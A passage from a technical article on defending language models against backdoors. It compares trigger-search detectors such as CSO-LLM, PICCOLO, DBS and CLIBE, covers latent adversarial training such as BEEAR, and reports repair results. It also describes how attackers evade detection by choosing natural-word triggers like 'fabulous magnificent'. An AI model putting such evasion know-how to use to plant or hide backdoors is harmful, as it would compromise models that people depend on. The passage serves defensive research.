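| CSO-LLM, tokens | 38 | 1 | 55 | 20 |
| CSO-LLM, vectors | 35 | 2 | – | – |
| Score only | 0 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| DBS | 15 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 3 | – |

Searching without the penalty found "mb" in every model but never identified the right target class, because natural words gave some other class a better score. PICCOLO did much worse here than on simpler tasks. On Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model that only had to distinguish positive from negative reviews, PICCOLO detected 71 of 80 backdoored models with no false alarms, and CSO-LLM's token search detected 75 with one false alarm.

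The token search took 1,400 minutes, nearly a day, for Qwen3-0.6B with only two classes, while the vector version took 20 minutes. It also builds a trigger one token at a time, so it needs parts of the trigger to have some effect, which may not be the case in an attack like SOS.

An attacker can also choose words that the penalty is meant to exclude. With "magnificent" as the trigger for positive reviews, the token search still detected all ten models. With "fabulous magnificent", neither version of the search detected any. That attack was less precise, because other words of praise also changed the prediction, with a median success rate of 42%. An existing filter for out-of-place words could also remove the trigger from the input. The researchers leave to future work models that write free text, where the attacker's target could be any sentence or recurring behavior.

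### Perturbing hidden states without returning to text

If the defender only wants to remove a backdoor, there may be no need to find its words. Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden activations directly and retrains the model to behave correctly anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(y,\ B_\theta(A(x)+\delta)\big).$$

For each text $x$ with desired answer $y$, the inner search finds the most harmful change $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$, and the outer step then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$. BEEAR (2024), a method for removing backdoors from instruction-tuned language models, looks for one change that brings out unwanted behaviour on many prompts, which is closer to what a trigger does than a separate change for each text. It retrains the model to resist this shared change.

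These methods don't need $\delta$ to be reachable. If the planted trigger changes the activations by less than $\varepsilon$, and the retrained model answers correctly for every change smaller than $\varepsilon$, the trigger can no longer work, even though most of the other changes correspond to no text. Proving that a backdoor exists is harder, because a clean model also fails under some unreachable changes, as the toy classifier does when the dog unit is set to 7. Retraining the classifier's head to ignore values above 4 would remove the backdoor if there is one, and otherwise wouldn't change how it classifies ordinary photographs.

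The limit $\varepsilon$ brings back the problem of scale. The planted trigger moves the cat from (3, 1) to (3, 7), a distance of 6. A real dog at (1, 4) is about 3.6 away from the cat, so training with a limit large enough to cover the trigger would also teach the model to call a dog a cat. Rescaling the dog unit by 0.1 reduces the trigger's distance to 0.6 and the dog's to about 2.0. A limit of 0.6 then covers the trigger without reaching the dog, although the original and rescaled networks give the same answer for every image.

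The CSO-LLM experiments had this problem with CLIBE, a detector that perturbs one layer of a language model within a fixed limit. Its original limits were 2.0 for BERT and 1.1 for RoBERTa, a related model. On Qwen3, whose largest weights are about nine times BERT's, the original limit made the search diverge, so the researchers reduced it to 0.5. At that setting, CLIBE detected 3 of the 40 backdoored Qwen3-4B models and wrongly flagged all ten clean ones. CLIBE was designed for triggers that vary from text to text, so tests with fixed phrases may understate how well it detects backdoors.

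The vector version of CSO-LLM shows that detection can still work without real tokens when other constraints are strong. It wrongly flagged 10 of 80 clean models across eight combinations of model and dataset, compared with 5 of 80 for the token search. The researchers suspect it does slightly worse because it can use vectors unlike any token. It gives the defender a verdict and a target class, but no phrase to test.

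Removal also depends on finding a perturbation that acts on the backdoor's own mechanism, and a perturbation can reach the target class without doing so. Sun and colleagues repeated InverTune's repair using the universal perturbation from its first step in place of the recovered trigger. This perturbation changed the image itself, and in the BadCLIP model it had pushed nearly every image towards "mushroom". After the repair, the planted trigger still succeeded 54.33% of the time, compared with 0.49% when they used the recovered trigger. Over the six attacks, the averages were 53.21% and 0.13%. BAN's repair worked without a trigger, but it trained against new noise as the model changed. InverTune's comparison used one fixed perturbation, which a model can learn to resist without losing the backdoor. Latent adversarial training repeats its inner search as the model changes, which should make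 this failure less likely.

A defender who removes a backdoor this way can't measure the attack success rate afterwards, because the defender has no trigger to test with. The retraining may also reduce the accuracy of a clean model, so *CSO-LLM* recommends repairing a model only after detecting a backdoor in it.
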